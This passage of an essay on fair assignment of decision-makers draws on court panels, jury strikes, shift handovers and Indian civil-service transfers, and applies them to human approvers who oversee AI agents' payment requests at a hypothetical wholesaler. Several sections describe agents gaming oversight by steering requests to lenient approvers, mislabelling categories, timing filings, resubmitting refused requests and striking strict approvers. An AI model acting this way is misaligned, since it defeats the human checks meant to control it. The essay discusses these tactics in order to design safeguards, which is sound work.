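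The critics have a point about the arithmetic. Panels decide by majority, so whoever picks two of the three members can control the verdict. Say a department has nine judges and four of them favour one side. If a computer draws all three members, that side gets a majority on the panel about 40% of the time. If the head can choose two, the head can give that side a majority every time. The head's control therefore depends on how much choice the president's procedure leaves. The head has no choice if the next two judges on a published list must join the rapporteur, but has nearly complete control if the rule is to pick "suitable" colleagues.

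A court could avoid both the delays and the suspicion by randomly sorting its nine judges into three trios every few months, then drawing one trio for each case. Each judge would have only one set of colleagues to schedule around. The wholesaler could pair its approvers the same way for payments that need two signatures.

### The Rowicz case

In *Rowicz*, a court in Warsaw asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a panel chosen by Poland's case-assignment software was a lawful court. The case, whose name is fictitious, arose from two appeals over late payments, according to CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*. The college of the Warsaw court had released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and the software had then drawn a replacement. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie*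 (2025), the Warsaw court considered the release arbitrary and contrary to national law. It also objected that nobody could inspect the source code or test how easily someone could manipulate the draw.

EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* points out that a random draw after an improper removal hides the impropriety, because the interference happened before the draw and the outcome looks like luck. If the wholesaler's owner can take a request away from a strict approver, he does not need to rig the draw for her replacement, since any other approver will probably suit him better.

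On 19 March 2026 Dean Spielmann, an advocate general, advised the court that EU law allows a number generator to assign cases at random without human involvement, provided that there are safeguards against arbitrary use and undue interference. He argued that EU law forbids national rules that let a court body take cases from a judge without set criteria and stated reasons, even if the judge agrees. In his view, the judge doesn't need a right to sue over the decision, so long as the parties or the court hearing the case can have its lawfulness reviewed.

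On 15 October 2026, the Court of Justice accepted the panel as an independent and impartial tribunal, although the first judge had no means of challenging the reassignment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). It also held that the software should operate under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and interference by unauthorized people. The first judge had left the cases at her own request, so the ruling is a poor precedent for taking work from an unwilling judge.

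Spielmann's demand for criteria and reasons is worth adopting in a company, whatever the law requires of courts. The company can easily list the grounds for taking a request away from an approver (illness, leave, a conflict of interest) and require the recorded reason to be one of them. A draw that anyone can repeat, like the internet engineers' lottery, would also address the Warsaw court's complaint about secrecy more fully than publishing the source code, because published code does not prove which program ran.

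### Keeping the choice away from AI agents

Evidence on judge shopping applies to AI agents better than most evidence about people, because judge shopping doesn't depend on bribery or friendship. A litigant needs only a record of past rulings and some control over where the case lands, and an agent with access to the approval log may have both. If the agent learns from which requests succeed, it could gradually start steering them to a lenient approver without anyone intending it. The party that files a request should therefore have no control over its category, place or time, or over how it is handled if it is returned.

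When different approvers handle different kinds of request, whoever sets the category can influence who reviews the request. The bankruptcy court in Houston reserved large, "complex" cases for two judges, and a company's own lawyers put a case in that group by filing a notice. One of the two judges, David Jones, resigned in 2023 after the discovery of his undisclosed relationship with a lawyer whose firm had worked on cases before him. At the wholesaler, an agent might label a $60,000 payment as software maintenance to send it to the chief engineer instead of the finance director. The system should set the category from records that the agent can't edit, such as the supplier's entry in the accounts, and send doubtful cases to both approvers.

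The Judicial Conference's policy suggests a sensible rule for companies with more than one location. If the wholesaler opens a second branch with one approver, she can decide local matters such as repairs to the branch's roof. A request that affects the whole company should be assigned at random among all the company's qualified approvers, wherever the agent files it.

Until 1988, a challenge to a federal regulation went to the appeals court that received the first petition, so lawyers raced to file. Now, if people file in several courts within ten days, a lottery chooses among those courts, and each gets one entry however many petitions it received. In 2021, officials drew a ping-pong ball from a drum to decide which court would hear the challenges to a vaccination rule for large employers. Both sides had filed in as many courts as they could that they thought would favor them, to improve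 their odds in the lottery.

An agent can wait indefinitely for an hour when only the lenient approver is on duty. The wholesaler could hold non-urgent requests until at least three approvers are available, then randomly assign them all at once. For urgent requests, a second approver drawn the next morning could review the decision. She couldn't undo a payment, but the agent would gain less from filing at 3 a.m.

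The Alabama lawyers' new suit came back to the judge they had tried to avoid, and a resubmitted request should likewise go back to the approver who refused it. An agent can reword a request in seconds, or have another agent file it, so comparing the text will catch few resubmissions. The system should instead compare what the requests would do, checking for the same recipient, a similar amount or the same piece of software. If a new request matches one from the past few months, the approver should also see why she refused the first.

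## Letting parties remove people who were drawn

A litigant who can't choose the judge may still be able to keep some people off the jury. American courts summon jurors at random, but nearly every state then lets the lawyers on each side remove several of them without giving a reason. These removals, called peremptory challenges, can undo much of what the random draw achieved.

### From the summons to the jury box

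To select a jury, a court summons people at random from a list, often of voters and licensed drivers. Those who turn up are the pool. The judge excuses people who can't serve, for example because of illness or lost wages, and then the judge and lawyers question the rest about their opinions and any links to the case.

Either side can ask the judge to remove someone for cause by showing that the person can't be impartial. There is usually no limit on these requests. Each side can then use a fixed number of peremptory challenges. The median state allows six a side in an ordinary felony trial (Halper and Kashner 2024, *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*).

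Suppose a fifth of the pool belongs to a minority. Twelve people drawn at random will include no minority members about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). If each side can remove six people, the court needs to draw 24 to end up with 12. One side can then remove every minority member if the 24 include six or fewer, which happens about 81% of the time.

| Strikes per side | People drawn | Chance that one side can ensure a jury with no minority members |
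|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7% |
| 1 | 14 | 20% |
| 3 | 18 | 50% |
| 6 | 24 | 81% |

The table shows what a lawyer could do, but few would use every strike this way, because they would have none left for anyone else.

### Who gets struck

Lawyers use strikes unevenly by race. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of death-penalty trials in North Carolina in which prosecutors struck 52.6% of the eligible black jurors and 25.7% of the others. In Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2019, prosecutors struck black people at a rate 40% above their share of the pool. Defence lawyers there struck black people at a rate 57% below their share and struck white people disproportionately often.

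The two sides' strikes push a jury's racial makeup in opposite directions, so their effects may largely cancel out, as earlier research cited by Halper and Kashner suggests. But juries with the same racial makeup can hold very different opinions.

The makeup of the pool can affect verdicts. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) compares similar felony trials in Florida between 2000 and 2010 that had different jury pools, since who turned up for jury service varied from day to day, largely by chance. Juries from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one black person. That person could affect the verdict without serving on the jury, because a prosecutor who strikes her has one fewer strike to use on everybody else. The study measures the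 effect of the pool, though, and can't show what would happen without strikes.

### From Batson to Pitchford

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. It later extended the rule to sex and to strikes by the defence. A judge applies the rule in three steps. The defence first points to signs that a strike was based on race. The prosecutor then gives a reason unrelated to race. Finally, the defence can argue that the reason is a pretext, and the judge decides.

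The second step is very easy to pass because the reason doesn't have to be persuasive. According to McMurdie and colleagues, more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had raised the issue on appeal by 2010, and none had won a reversal on it.

Showing a pattern of racial discrimination took an extreme record in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). The state tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders, and across those trials it struck 41 of the 42 black jurors it could have removed. In the sixth trial, prosecutors asked a total of 145 questions of the five black people they struck and 12 of the 11 white people who sat on the jury. The court overturned the conviction by seven votes to two.

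The same district attorney had prosecuted Terry Pitchford, whose case led to the latest ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026). The prosecutor struck four of the five remaining black jurors. He said that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young, unmarried father. The trial judge accepted each reason as neutral and moved on without letting the defence reply. Pitchford's lawyers later argued that the prosecutor had kept white jurors in the same circumstances.

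On 28 May 2026, the court ruled five to four that Mississippi's highest court had unreasonably decided that Pitchford had given up that argument. The majority did not decide whether the prosecutor's reasons were false. By then, Pitchford had spent more than 20 years in prison.

Some states have tried to make the test harder to evade. Since 2018, judges in Washington state have had to reject a strike if an objective observer could see race or ethnicity as a factor in it, whatever the lawyer intended. They must also presume that certain reasons for a strike are invalid, including a juror's distrust of the police. Appeals courts in the state reversed only one strike between 1995 and 2017 but have reversed at least eight since the rule took effect.

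### England, Canada and Arizona abolish strikes

England abolished peremptory challenges in 1988. Prosecutors there can still ask a juror to "stand by" without giving a reason, although official guidelines limit this to rare cases. Canada abolished peremptory challenges in 2019, a year after a Saskatchewan jury acquitted Gerald Stanley, a white farmer, of killing Colten Boushie, a young Cree man. The defence had used the challenges to remove potential jurors who appeared to be Indigenous.

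Arizona became the first American state to abolish strikes, from 1 January 2022. To remove a juror, a party must now persuade the judge that the juror probably can't be fair. The state also told judges to allow more time for questions and to stop coaxing doubtful jurors into saying that they could be impartial. In February 2022 a House committee voted six to four for a bill to restore strikes in criminal trials, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (2022). The bill did not become law.

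Opponents had predicted deadlocked juries and slower trials. McMurdie and colleagues found little sign of either in Maricopa County:

| | Before (2018–19 or 2019) | After (from 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 27 of 409 (6.6%) | 13 of 195 (6.7%) |
| Charges tried by jury that ended in conviction | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to choose a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
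| Prospective jurors needed per juror seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The number of people of colour on criminal juries rose by 6% and the number of Hispanic jurors by 15%. On civil juries, the number of Hispanic jurors fell by 4%. The pandemic, new questionnaires and higher pay for jurors may all have contributed. McMurdie is one of the two judges who petitioned for abolition, so he is not a neutral observer.

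Halper and Kashner found a much larger effect on verdicts when they compared jury trials in Maricopa County with trials in New Mexico, which kept its strikes. Hispanic defendants in Maricopa had been about 8 percentage points more likely to be convicted than other defendants. After 2022 they were about 6 points less likely, a shift of about 13 points.

This is hard to reconcile with the modest change in who served. Fewer than 20% of jurors in the county were Hispanic in 2019, so a 15% increase would add about one Hispanic juror to every three juries of twelve. Jurors may have changed in other ways, such as their attitude to the police, but Halper and Kashner had no data on jurors. They also inferred defendants' ethnicity from surnames. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 23 points, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

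### The case for keeping strikes

Abolition may also move discrimination to an earlier stage. Harawa (2025), in *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives*, points out that removals for cause already fall more heavily on people of colour, partly because bad experiences with the police can count as bias. In Pitchford's case, 40 black residents reported for jury service, and the court excused 30 of them for cause, mainly over their views on the death penalty, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row in Racial Bias Case*. The strikes that reached the Supreme Court removed four people.

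Harawa also argues that defendants have very little power in a criminal trial and strikes give them some say in who judges them. A survey of 195 people in Arizona's courts, *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, found that judges mostly supported the ban because it saved time, while trial lawyers regretted losing control and thought trials were less fair. But some defenders may have adapted. *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, which draws on interviews with public defenders, concludes that abolition is workable, given the wider questioning of potential jurors that came with it.

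The traditional argument for strikes is that they remove extreme jurors whose bias nobody can prove. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2021) tests this argument with a model in which both sides can see each potential juror's probability of voting to convict. The prosecution strikes people with low probabilities and the defence strikes people with high ones. In one procedure, the lawyers see everybody before they strike anyone, and in the other, they have to accept or strike each person without knowing who comes next.

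Here are the results for a jury of twelve with six strikes a side, when the minority is much less inclined to convict than the majority:

| | Juries with someone from the tenth of people least likely to convict | Juries with a minority member |
|---|---|---|
| No strikes | Over 70% | Over 70% |
| Strike one by one | 29% | 17% |
| See everyone first | Under 1% | 2% |

The minority makes up a quarter of the population in the first column of results and a tenth in the second. Strikes are very good at removing extreme jurors, and for the same reason they also remove most of a minority whose opinions differ from everyone else's. When the minority and the majority think more alike, the choice of procedure matters much less for the minority. Giving each side more strikes removes more extreme jurors and more of the minority.

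### Objections to an approver

No lawyer can read jurors as accurately as the model assumes. An AI agent that can read the approval log might come closer.

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing department, run mostly by agents, needs two signatures on a payment. The company draws two of its six bookkeepers. Two of the six are strict and would catch a false invoice, and the other four would miss it. The table shows the chance that at least one strict bookkeeper is on the panel if purchasing can strike names before the draw, and if an auditor who wants strict bookkeepers can do so too:

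| Strikes by purchasing | Strikes by the auditor | Chance of a strict bookkeeper on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% |

Giving both sides the same number of strikes doesn't make the panel balanced. With two strikes each, purchasing can remove both strict bookkeepers, but the auditor can remove only two of the four lenient ones.

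Purchasing also files requests every day, so even one strike per request would let it exclude the same person permanently, whereas a defendant's strike affects only one trial. Something similar happened in California, where each side in a case can remove one judge without proving bias. After Judge Thomas Goethals began examining how Orange County prosecutors used jailhouse informants, the district attorney's office used this right to keep him off most of its murder cases. In 2016 an appeals court criticized the practice but held that precedent allowed it.

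The wholesaler should therefore not let whoever files a request, agent or manager, object to a name without giving a reason. But an employee facing dismissal will probably use an objection only once and has more to lose than anyone else, so letting him strike one name without a reason would do little harm and might make him trust the result more. Harawa discusses a similar arrangement for trials, in which only prosecutors would lose their strikes.

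Objections with a reason need a short list of grounds that somebody can check against records:

- The approver or a close relative has a financial interest in the outcome.
- She helped prepare the request, or recently worked on the team that filed it.
- She has a close friendship or a personal dispute with someone the decision affects.

Neither a record of refusing requests nor distrust of AI agents should be on the list. Distrust of AI agents should be left off for much the same reason that Washington presumes a juror's distrust of the police to be an invalid reason for removal. A rule that removed anyone "opposed to automation" would, like the removals over the death penalty in Pitchford's case, exclude the most sceptical people while appearing to be about impartiality.

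An agent should be able to report a fact, such as an approver's shares in a supplier, but someone outside the requesting department has to decide whether it disqualifies her. The outside auditor or another approver drawn by lot could do this. Whoever decides should check whether the same ground applies to approvers the department did not object to, a comparison Pitchford's lawyers were not allowed to make. An agent can produce a plausible reason for any objection in seconds, so a well-written reason is no evidence that the objection is justified.

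If the company keeps the approver's name secret until she has decided, to guard against bribery, nobody can object to her beforehand. The company can solve most of this problem by checking for conflicts of interest before the draw. Each approver registers her interests and relationships, and the system leaves her out of the draw for any request that involves them. The employee facing dismissal can use his one objection to remove someone from the list of everyone eligible. If he learns afterwards that the approver had an undeclared conflict, a newly drawn approver should decide the case again.

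Approvers should also be able to withdraw, but only on one of the listed grounds. Otherwise they could avoid every difficult case. Sometimes everyone in the pool has a conflict, for example when an agent proposes to cut the whole staff's pay. American judges occasionally face this problem when they have to rule on their own salaries. They follow a "rule of necessity" that lets a judge with a conflict hear a case if every other judge has the same conflict. A company can usually do better by asking an outsider to decide, such as a non-executive director whose pay the proposal doesn't affect.

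## Handing over from one approver to the next

Rotation, term limits and lots all replace one approver with another, and every replacement requires a handover, in which the newcomer takes on the responsibility and needs the information that goes with it. Suppose Femi has approved the wholesaler's payments for three months and Ana takes over on Monday. A handover can't give Ana everything Femi learned in that time, but it should cover four things:

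- Open requests. A $60,000 invoice is waiting because the warehouse has not confirmed the delivery.
- Refusals and the reasons for them. Femi refused a $45,000 payment because the supplier's bank details had changed and nobody there could say why.
- Promises. She told another supplier that he would have an answer by Wednesday.
- Suspicions. Two new suppliers have the same postal address.

The company's software can list the open requests, but Femi may be the only person who knows much of the rest. If Ana doesn't hear about the refusal and an agent files the $45,000 payment again on Monday, she will have no reason to doubt it. This can happen without the agent trying to deceive anyone. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software developers grant permissions to AI agents, had refused several requests, and the agent found another way to continue.

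### Piper Alpha and Texas City

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had two pumps for condensate, a light liquid fuel, with one running and the other on standby. On 6 July 1988 workers took pump A out of service for maintenance on its motor coupling. Under a separate permit, they also removed its pressure relief valve and almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate, which nobody tested for leaks. The valve belonged in the module above, so nobody standing at the pump could see it was missing, as Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* points out.

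At the evening shift change the crews discussed the work on the pump, but nobody mentioned the valve. Nobody had recorded it in the control room or maintenance logs either, according to *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from CCPS, an American centre for chemical safety. At about 21.45 pump B stopped and would not restart. The night crew probably knew that pump A was out of service, but its maintenance had not begun, so trying to start pump A was not unreasonable, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. Fuel escaped and exploded, and the fires killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Because the platform was destroyed, the public inquiry under Lord Cullen had to rely largely on witnesses for this account. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* calls it the most likely one.

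The night crew received true but incomplete information. Femi would make the same mistake if she told Ana that a new supplier's first invoice is on hold, but not that she had already exempted its later invoices from the warehouse check. A handover record should therefore link every open request to anything already approved for the same supplier or software.

During the night before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, an operator in a satellite control room began filling a distillation tower for a start-up. He left early, so the handover was short and did not involve him, according to safety consultant Brazier's (2007) summary of the official report. The log was brief and did not make clear to the day shift how much liquid was already in the equipment. The day shift added more, and the tower overfilled. Liquid shot out of a stack and exploded, killing 15 people and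 injuring 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

Both accidents had causes other than bad handovers. At Texas City, for example, faulty instruments misled the day shift, and no one covered for a supervisor who left for a family emergency. Accident inquiries cover only handovers that came before a disaster, so they can't show how often a poor handover does harm. Hospitals are a better source for that.

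### What a standard handover did in hospitals

I-PASS is a method for handing over patients when doctors change shifts. The name is made from the first letters of its five parts, which translate fairly easily to approvers:

| Part | On a hospital ward | For a payment approver |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Which open requests could do the most harm |
| Patient summary | History and treatment so far | What the request is for and what she has checked |
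| Action list | What to do, and by when | Checks still to make and promises to keep |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and the response | What to do if the bank details change again |
| Synthesis by receiver | The new doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The new approver does the same |

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a handover method with trainee doctors in nine children's hospitals. The hospitals trained the doctors, had senior colleagues observe their handovers, and ran a campaign to keep the method in use. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and cases of preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions (30%). Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

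The study compared each hospital with itself before and after the change, so something else could have caused the improvement, as The Hospitalist notes. But harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes this less likely, because healthier patients or sloppier counting would probably have reduced that harm too. Errors fell significantly in only six of the nine hospitals, so the method doesn't work equally well everywhere.

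Later studies also found that I-PASS improves handovers, but its effect on patients is less clear. A programme in 32 hospitals, some of them for adults, also greatly reduced harm linked to handovers (Medical Xpress, 2022), but the study relied on staff reports. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handovers and found that eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly. Most of the evidence also comes from trainees, and it is less certain that experienced doctors will keep using the method, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. Approvers are more likely to resemble the experienced doctors.

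At the hospitals' pace of 2.5 minutes for each handover item, an approver would need 50 minutes to hand over 20 open requests. A company that picks an approver at random for each request and has her decide at once, as Athens did with its jurors, will have very few open requests to hand over. It will still need to tell later approvers which requests were refused.

### The first ten minutes after a change of controller

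Air traffic controllers hand over several times a day. Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006) reviewed 154 documents from 45 years in *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* and repeatedly found that controllers let aircraft get too close together most often just after taking over a position. However, official investigators blamed the handover briefing for only a small share of errors.

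Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Every session has a first ten minutes, but few have a tenth. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, obtained records of almost 1.4 million sessions in 2006 at the six American regional centres with the most errors. Dividing the errors in each period by the number of controllers still at work removes most of the pattern:

| Time since taking over | Errors | Errors per 100,000 controllers in each ten minutes |
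|---|---|---|
| 0–10 minutes | 52 | 3.7 |
| 10–30 minutes | 93 | 3.8 |
| 30–60 minutes | 85 | 3.3 |
| 60–80 minutes | 41 | 4.6 |
| 80–120 minutes | 17 | 2.9 |

The first ten minutes were about as safe as the next twenty. The rise in errors between 60 and 80 minutes might be a sign of tiredness, as Bailey suggests, but it is weak evidence. There were 41 errors in that period, compared with about 31 expected at the average rate of the other periods. Chance could explain the difference, particularly since nobody had picked out that period beforehand.

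These controllers were already following a careful procedure, so the table shows only the risk that remained, not that handovers are harmless. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, sets out that procedure in *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014). The incoming controller first reads the status displays, watches the traffic and listens to the radio without a briefing. The outgoing controller then briefs her and answers her questions. She states that she has taken over, and he stays to check that neither of them missed anything. A later change to the FAA's order also requires controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

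The checklist can't ensure that the newcomer takes in what she hears. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, looked at 1,965 errors. Investigators had linked 455 of them to the briefing, but the reports included what had gone wrong with it in only 37 cases. The two main problems in those cases, which were about equally common, were that the outgoing controller left something out or that the incoming one did not use what she had been told. In the first ten minutes, unused information was almost twice as common as missing information. These numbers are very small, but they fit the I-PASS rule that the receiver should repeat the main points.

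Air traffic controllers often work in pairs, and European guidance recommends not replacing both at once where possible (*Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*). This is another reason to stagger approvers' terms, especially where payments need two signatures.

### How long to approve without a break

Shorter sessions keep approvers fresher but create more handovers. Hospitals faced the same trade-off when American regulators limited trainee doctors' working hours. The limits almost certainly increased the number of handovers, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014).

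Randomized trials have not consistently favoured either shorter shifts or fewer handovers. In the FIRST trial, 117 American surgical training programmes either kept the standard limits on trainees' working hours or could let trainees stay longer to avoid handovers. About 9% of patients died or had a serious complication in both groups. The ROSTERS trial, in six children's intensive care units, compared shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of at most 16. Doctors on the shorter schedule made more serious errors, 97 per 1,000 patient-days against 79, but they also had more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A company that halves its approvers' sessions but gives them twice as many requests an hour should expect no benefit.

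Doctors' shifts are far longer than any sensible approval session, so research on watching for rare events is a better guide. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they did not get worse. An approver looking for one false invoice among hundreds of good ones has a similar task, but having to think about each request may keep her more alert.

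On this evidence, half an hour is a reasonable session when nearly every request is routine, and an hour is reasonable when the requests vary and need thought. American controllers in Bailey's data worked an average of 55 minutes at a time. But hourly changes over an eight-hour day would mean seven handovers. If each took ten minutes and ordinary requests had to wait, ordinary approvals would stop for a total of 70 minutes, or about 15% of the day.

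Approvers can avoid most of this because an invoice, unlike an aeroplane, can wait for 15 minutes. Each request should stay with the approver who received it until she decides, and she should get no new ones during her break, so the break needs no handover. Urgent requests that arrive in the meantime go to a second approver, and a full handover takes place only when someone's turn on the rota ends.

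### Long runs of agents' requests

Breaks probably don't stop people from slowly growing used to approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed software changes proposed by AI coding agents, over about seven months in 2025. They approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

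Agents improved during 2025, so approving more of their work may have been sensible, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality to test this. Their findings suggest that habit also played a part. The proposed changes did not get smaller, approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The typical reviewer made only 17 reviews, so any habit must have formed quickly. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals by one person.

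People who approve agents' individual actions face many more requests than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the action had been approved automatically. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, have both called this kind of approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

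Asking an approver to review more requests can therefore make a company less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose the wholesaler's agents make 400 requests a day, ten of them bad. If a filter sends an approver the 50 riskiest, including eight of the bad ones, and she catches 90% of those, she stops about seven. If she reviews all 400 and her catch rate falls to 50%, she stops five. These catch rates are invented, but a company can measure its own by planting requests with known errors at different times in a session.

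An organization can also track how long approvers take to review each request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when requests get more complex. If an approver's review times usually drop after 40 minutes, her sessions should end before then.

### A handover procedure for approvers

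The wholesaler could use the following procedure when Femi's turn ends. Most of it comes from the hospitals and the FAA.

1. Femi stops taking new requests and finishes whatever she can decide properly in the time left. She doesn't rush the rest to clear her list.
2. The system lists the open requests, recent refusals and linked approvals from records that the agents can't edit. Femi adds her reasons, promises and suspicions in her own words. She shouldn't have an agent write the summary, at least not one whose requests she has been judging.
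3. Ana reads the list and the requests alone, and notes what she would do with each open one.
4. They talk. Femi explains what is unfinished, starting with whatever could do the most harm. Ana repeats it in her own words, including what she will do next, and Femi corrects her. The company records the conversation.
5. Ana confirms in the system that she has taken over. Until that moment Femi is responsible, so there is never a gap or any doubt about who decides.
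6. Ana approves nothing for the first ten minutes. She uses the time to check the list against the live queue. If something can't wait, both of them must agree to it.
7. Femi stays available for those ten minutes, and for questions over the next week.

Bailey's figures give only weak support for the ten-minute pause, since controllers made no more errors just after taking over than a little later. But a short wait hardly inconveniences the wholesaler. Without it, an agent that has learned from the log that new approvers say yes more readily could time its doubtful requests to arrive just after each change.

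Agents shouldn't be able to read Femi's notes either. A list of her suspicions would show a crooked supplier, or an agent working for one, what to change.

### When the outgoing approver passes on a bias

A thorough handover can also defeat the purpose of rotation. Suppose Femi tells Ana that one supplier is always fine and not worth much time. Femi may believe this after seeing two hundred correct invoices, or the supplier may be paying her, in which case the handover is her last chance to protect him. Either way, Ana starts with Femi's blind spot and could lose much of the advantage that Florida's new restaurant inspectors had.

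Air traffic control offers little help here because its handovers have the opposite aim. Bailey and colleagues consider it a mistake for an incoming controller to rely on her own feel for the traffic before she understands her predecessor's plan. That makes sense when aircraft are already following the plan. Ana needs to know Femi's plan for a half-installed software change, but not for an unpaid invoice.

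For new decisions, the order of the handover is the main thing that keeps Ana's judgment independent. She writes down her own view in step 3, before Femi can influence it, and the system keeps both versions if she later changes her mind. At that stage, she should see only facts she can check, such as "The bank details changed on 3 May and nobody answered the number on file". Opinions such as "I don't trust them" can wait until step 4.

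The company could go further and ban recommendations to approve but still allow warnings. A mistaken reassurance can lose the company the whole payment, while a mistaken warning usually causes a delay and some extra checking. However, an outgoing approver with a grudge could use warnings to hold up a supplier's invoices for months. Every warning should therefore rest on something Ana can verify, and should lapse if she checks it and finds nothing.

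To find out how much the notes influence Ana, the wholesaler could withhold them for one open request in ten, chosen at random, until she has decided. The payment would wait until she had read the notes. If she agrees with Femi's view far more often when she has seen the notes, she is getting either useful information or Femi's prejudices from them. An outside auditor would then have to review the requests on which Ana and Femi disagreed to see who was right.

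## Deciding who controls the rota

Whoever can move approvers can punish refusals without bribing or dismissing anyone. Femi hands over to Ana because her three months are up. If the head of purchasing drew up the rota, he could instead move Femi to stock-taking the morning after she refused the $45,000 payment. The records would show an ordinary change of approver, but Ana would know that refusing a payment could get her moved too, so she would probably approve the next payment to a supplier with doubtful bank details.

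India offers some of the best evidence on this, because its constitution prevents state politicians from dismissing senior officials but lets them move the officials from post to post.

### Posts for sale in the canal department

Between 1976 and 1981 the researcher Robert Wade made six long visits to a small area of southern India to study how its irrigation canals worked. Engineers, other officials and farmers told him that engineers bought their posts. NIPFP's *Black Incomes from Public Expenditure*, from an Indian institute for public finance, summarises what he found:

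| Rupees | Executive engineer | Assistant engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Official pay per year | 28,500 | 23,000 |
| Illicit income per year | At least 260,000 | About 80,000 |
| Price of the post | 50,000–400,000 | 25,000–50,000 |

The illicit income came from contractors, who overcharged for maintenance and shared the proceeds, and from farmers who paid for water. The minister in charge of transfers sold the executive engineers' posts. Senior officers and one or two local legislators shared the money paid for the assistants' posts.

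At Wade's average, an executive engineer who paid 200,000 rupees for his post would need about nine months to earn it back. The minister could transfer him sooner, so he had to keep the minister happy. Wade saw transfers as the politicians' main hold over officials, since they could transfer anyone who would not pay or would not favour the contractors they preferred. Frequent transfers also gave the minister more posts to sell.

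Wade's figures come from informal interviews, and NIPFP warns that only other interviews support this kind of evidence. If he was right, a guaranteed term would stop the minister from threatening to remove an engineer who had already paid for a post, but it would also make the post worth more to a buyer. The company has to take both appointment and removal away from the person who could sell them.

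### What happens when the chief minister changes

*Traveling Agents*, by Iyer and Mani, measures political transfers in the Indian Administrative Service, whose few thousand officers run districts and state departments. Officers enter by competitive examination. A state's chief minister can't dismiss or demote them, but can move them from the finance department to youth affairs, which most officers would regard as a demotion.

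The study followed 2,802 officers in 19 states from 1980 to 2004. Each year an officer had a 53% chance of being moved, and the average posting lasted 16 months, although official bodies recommended three to five years. When a new chief minister took office, the chance of a move rose by about 5 percentage points. Most of the extra transfers came in the first four months.

Chief ministers who took over between elections moved almost as many people, and officials could hardly have planned for those changes, so the transfers were not just routine moves timed around elections. Most of the extra moves did not involve a promotion either. Officers who had ranked among the top 20 in their entry year were about 2 percentage points less likely to be moved, which suggests that politicians wanted to keep the most capable people whatever their loyalties.

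Changes of chief minister account for very few of the transfers. States changed chief minister about every three years, so the extra 5 points in those years add less than 2 points to the yearly average of 53%. Sitting politicians may have ordered many of the other transfers for similar reasons, but the comparison can't show whether they did. Iyer and Mani found no consistent difference in road building or immunization between districts with many transfers and districts with few.

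Their explanation of how officers respond is more worrying for a company. A junior officer can get good posts by becoming an expert or by being loyal to a politician, and the less able have more reason to choose loyalty. In Uttar Pradesh, officers of the same caste as the chief minister's core voters were more likely to hold important posts. An approver whose post depends on the head of purchasing may likewise learn what he likes instead of how to spot false invoices.

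### A minimum term that governments can override

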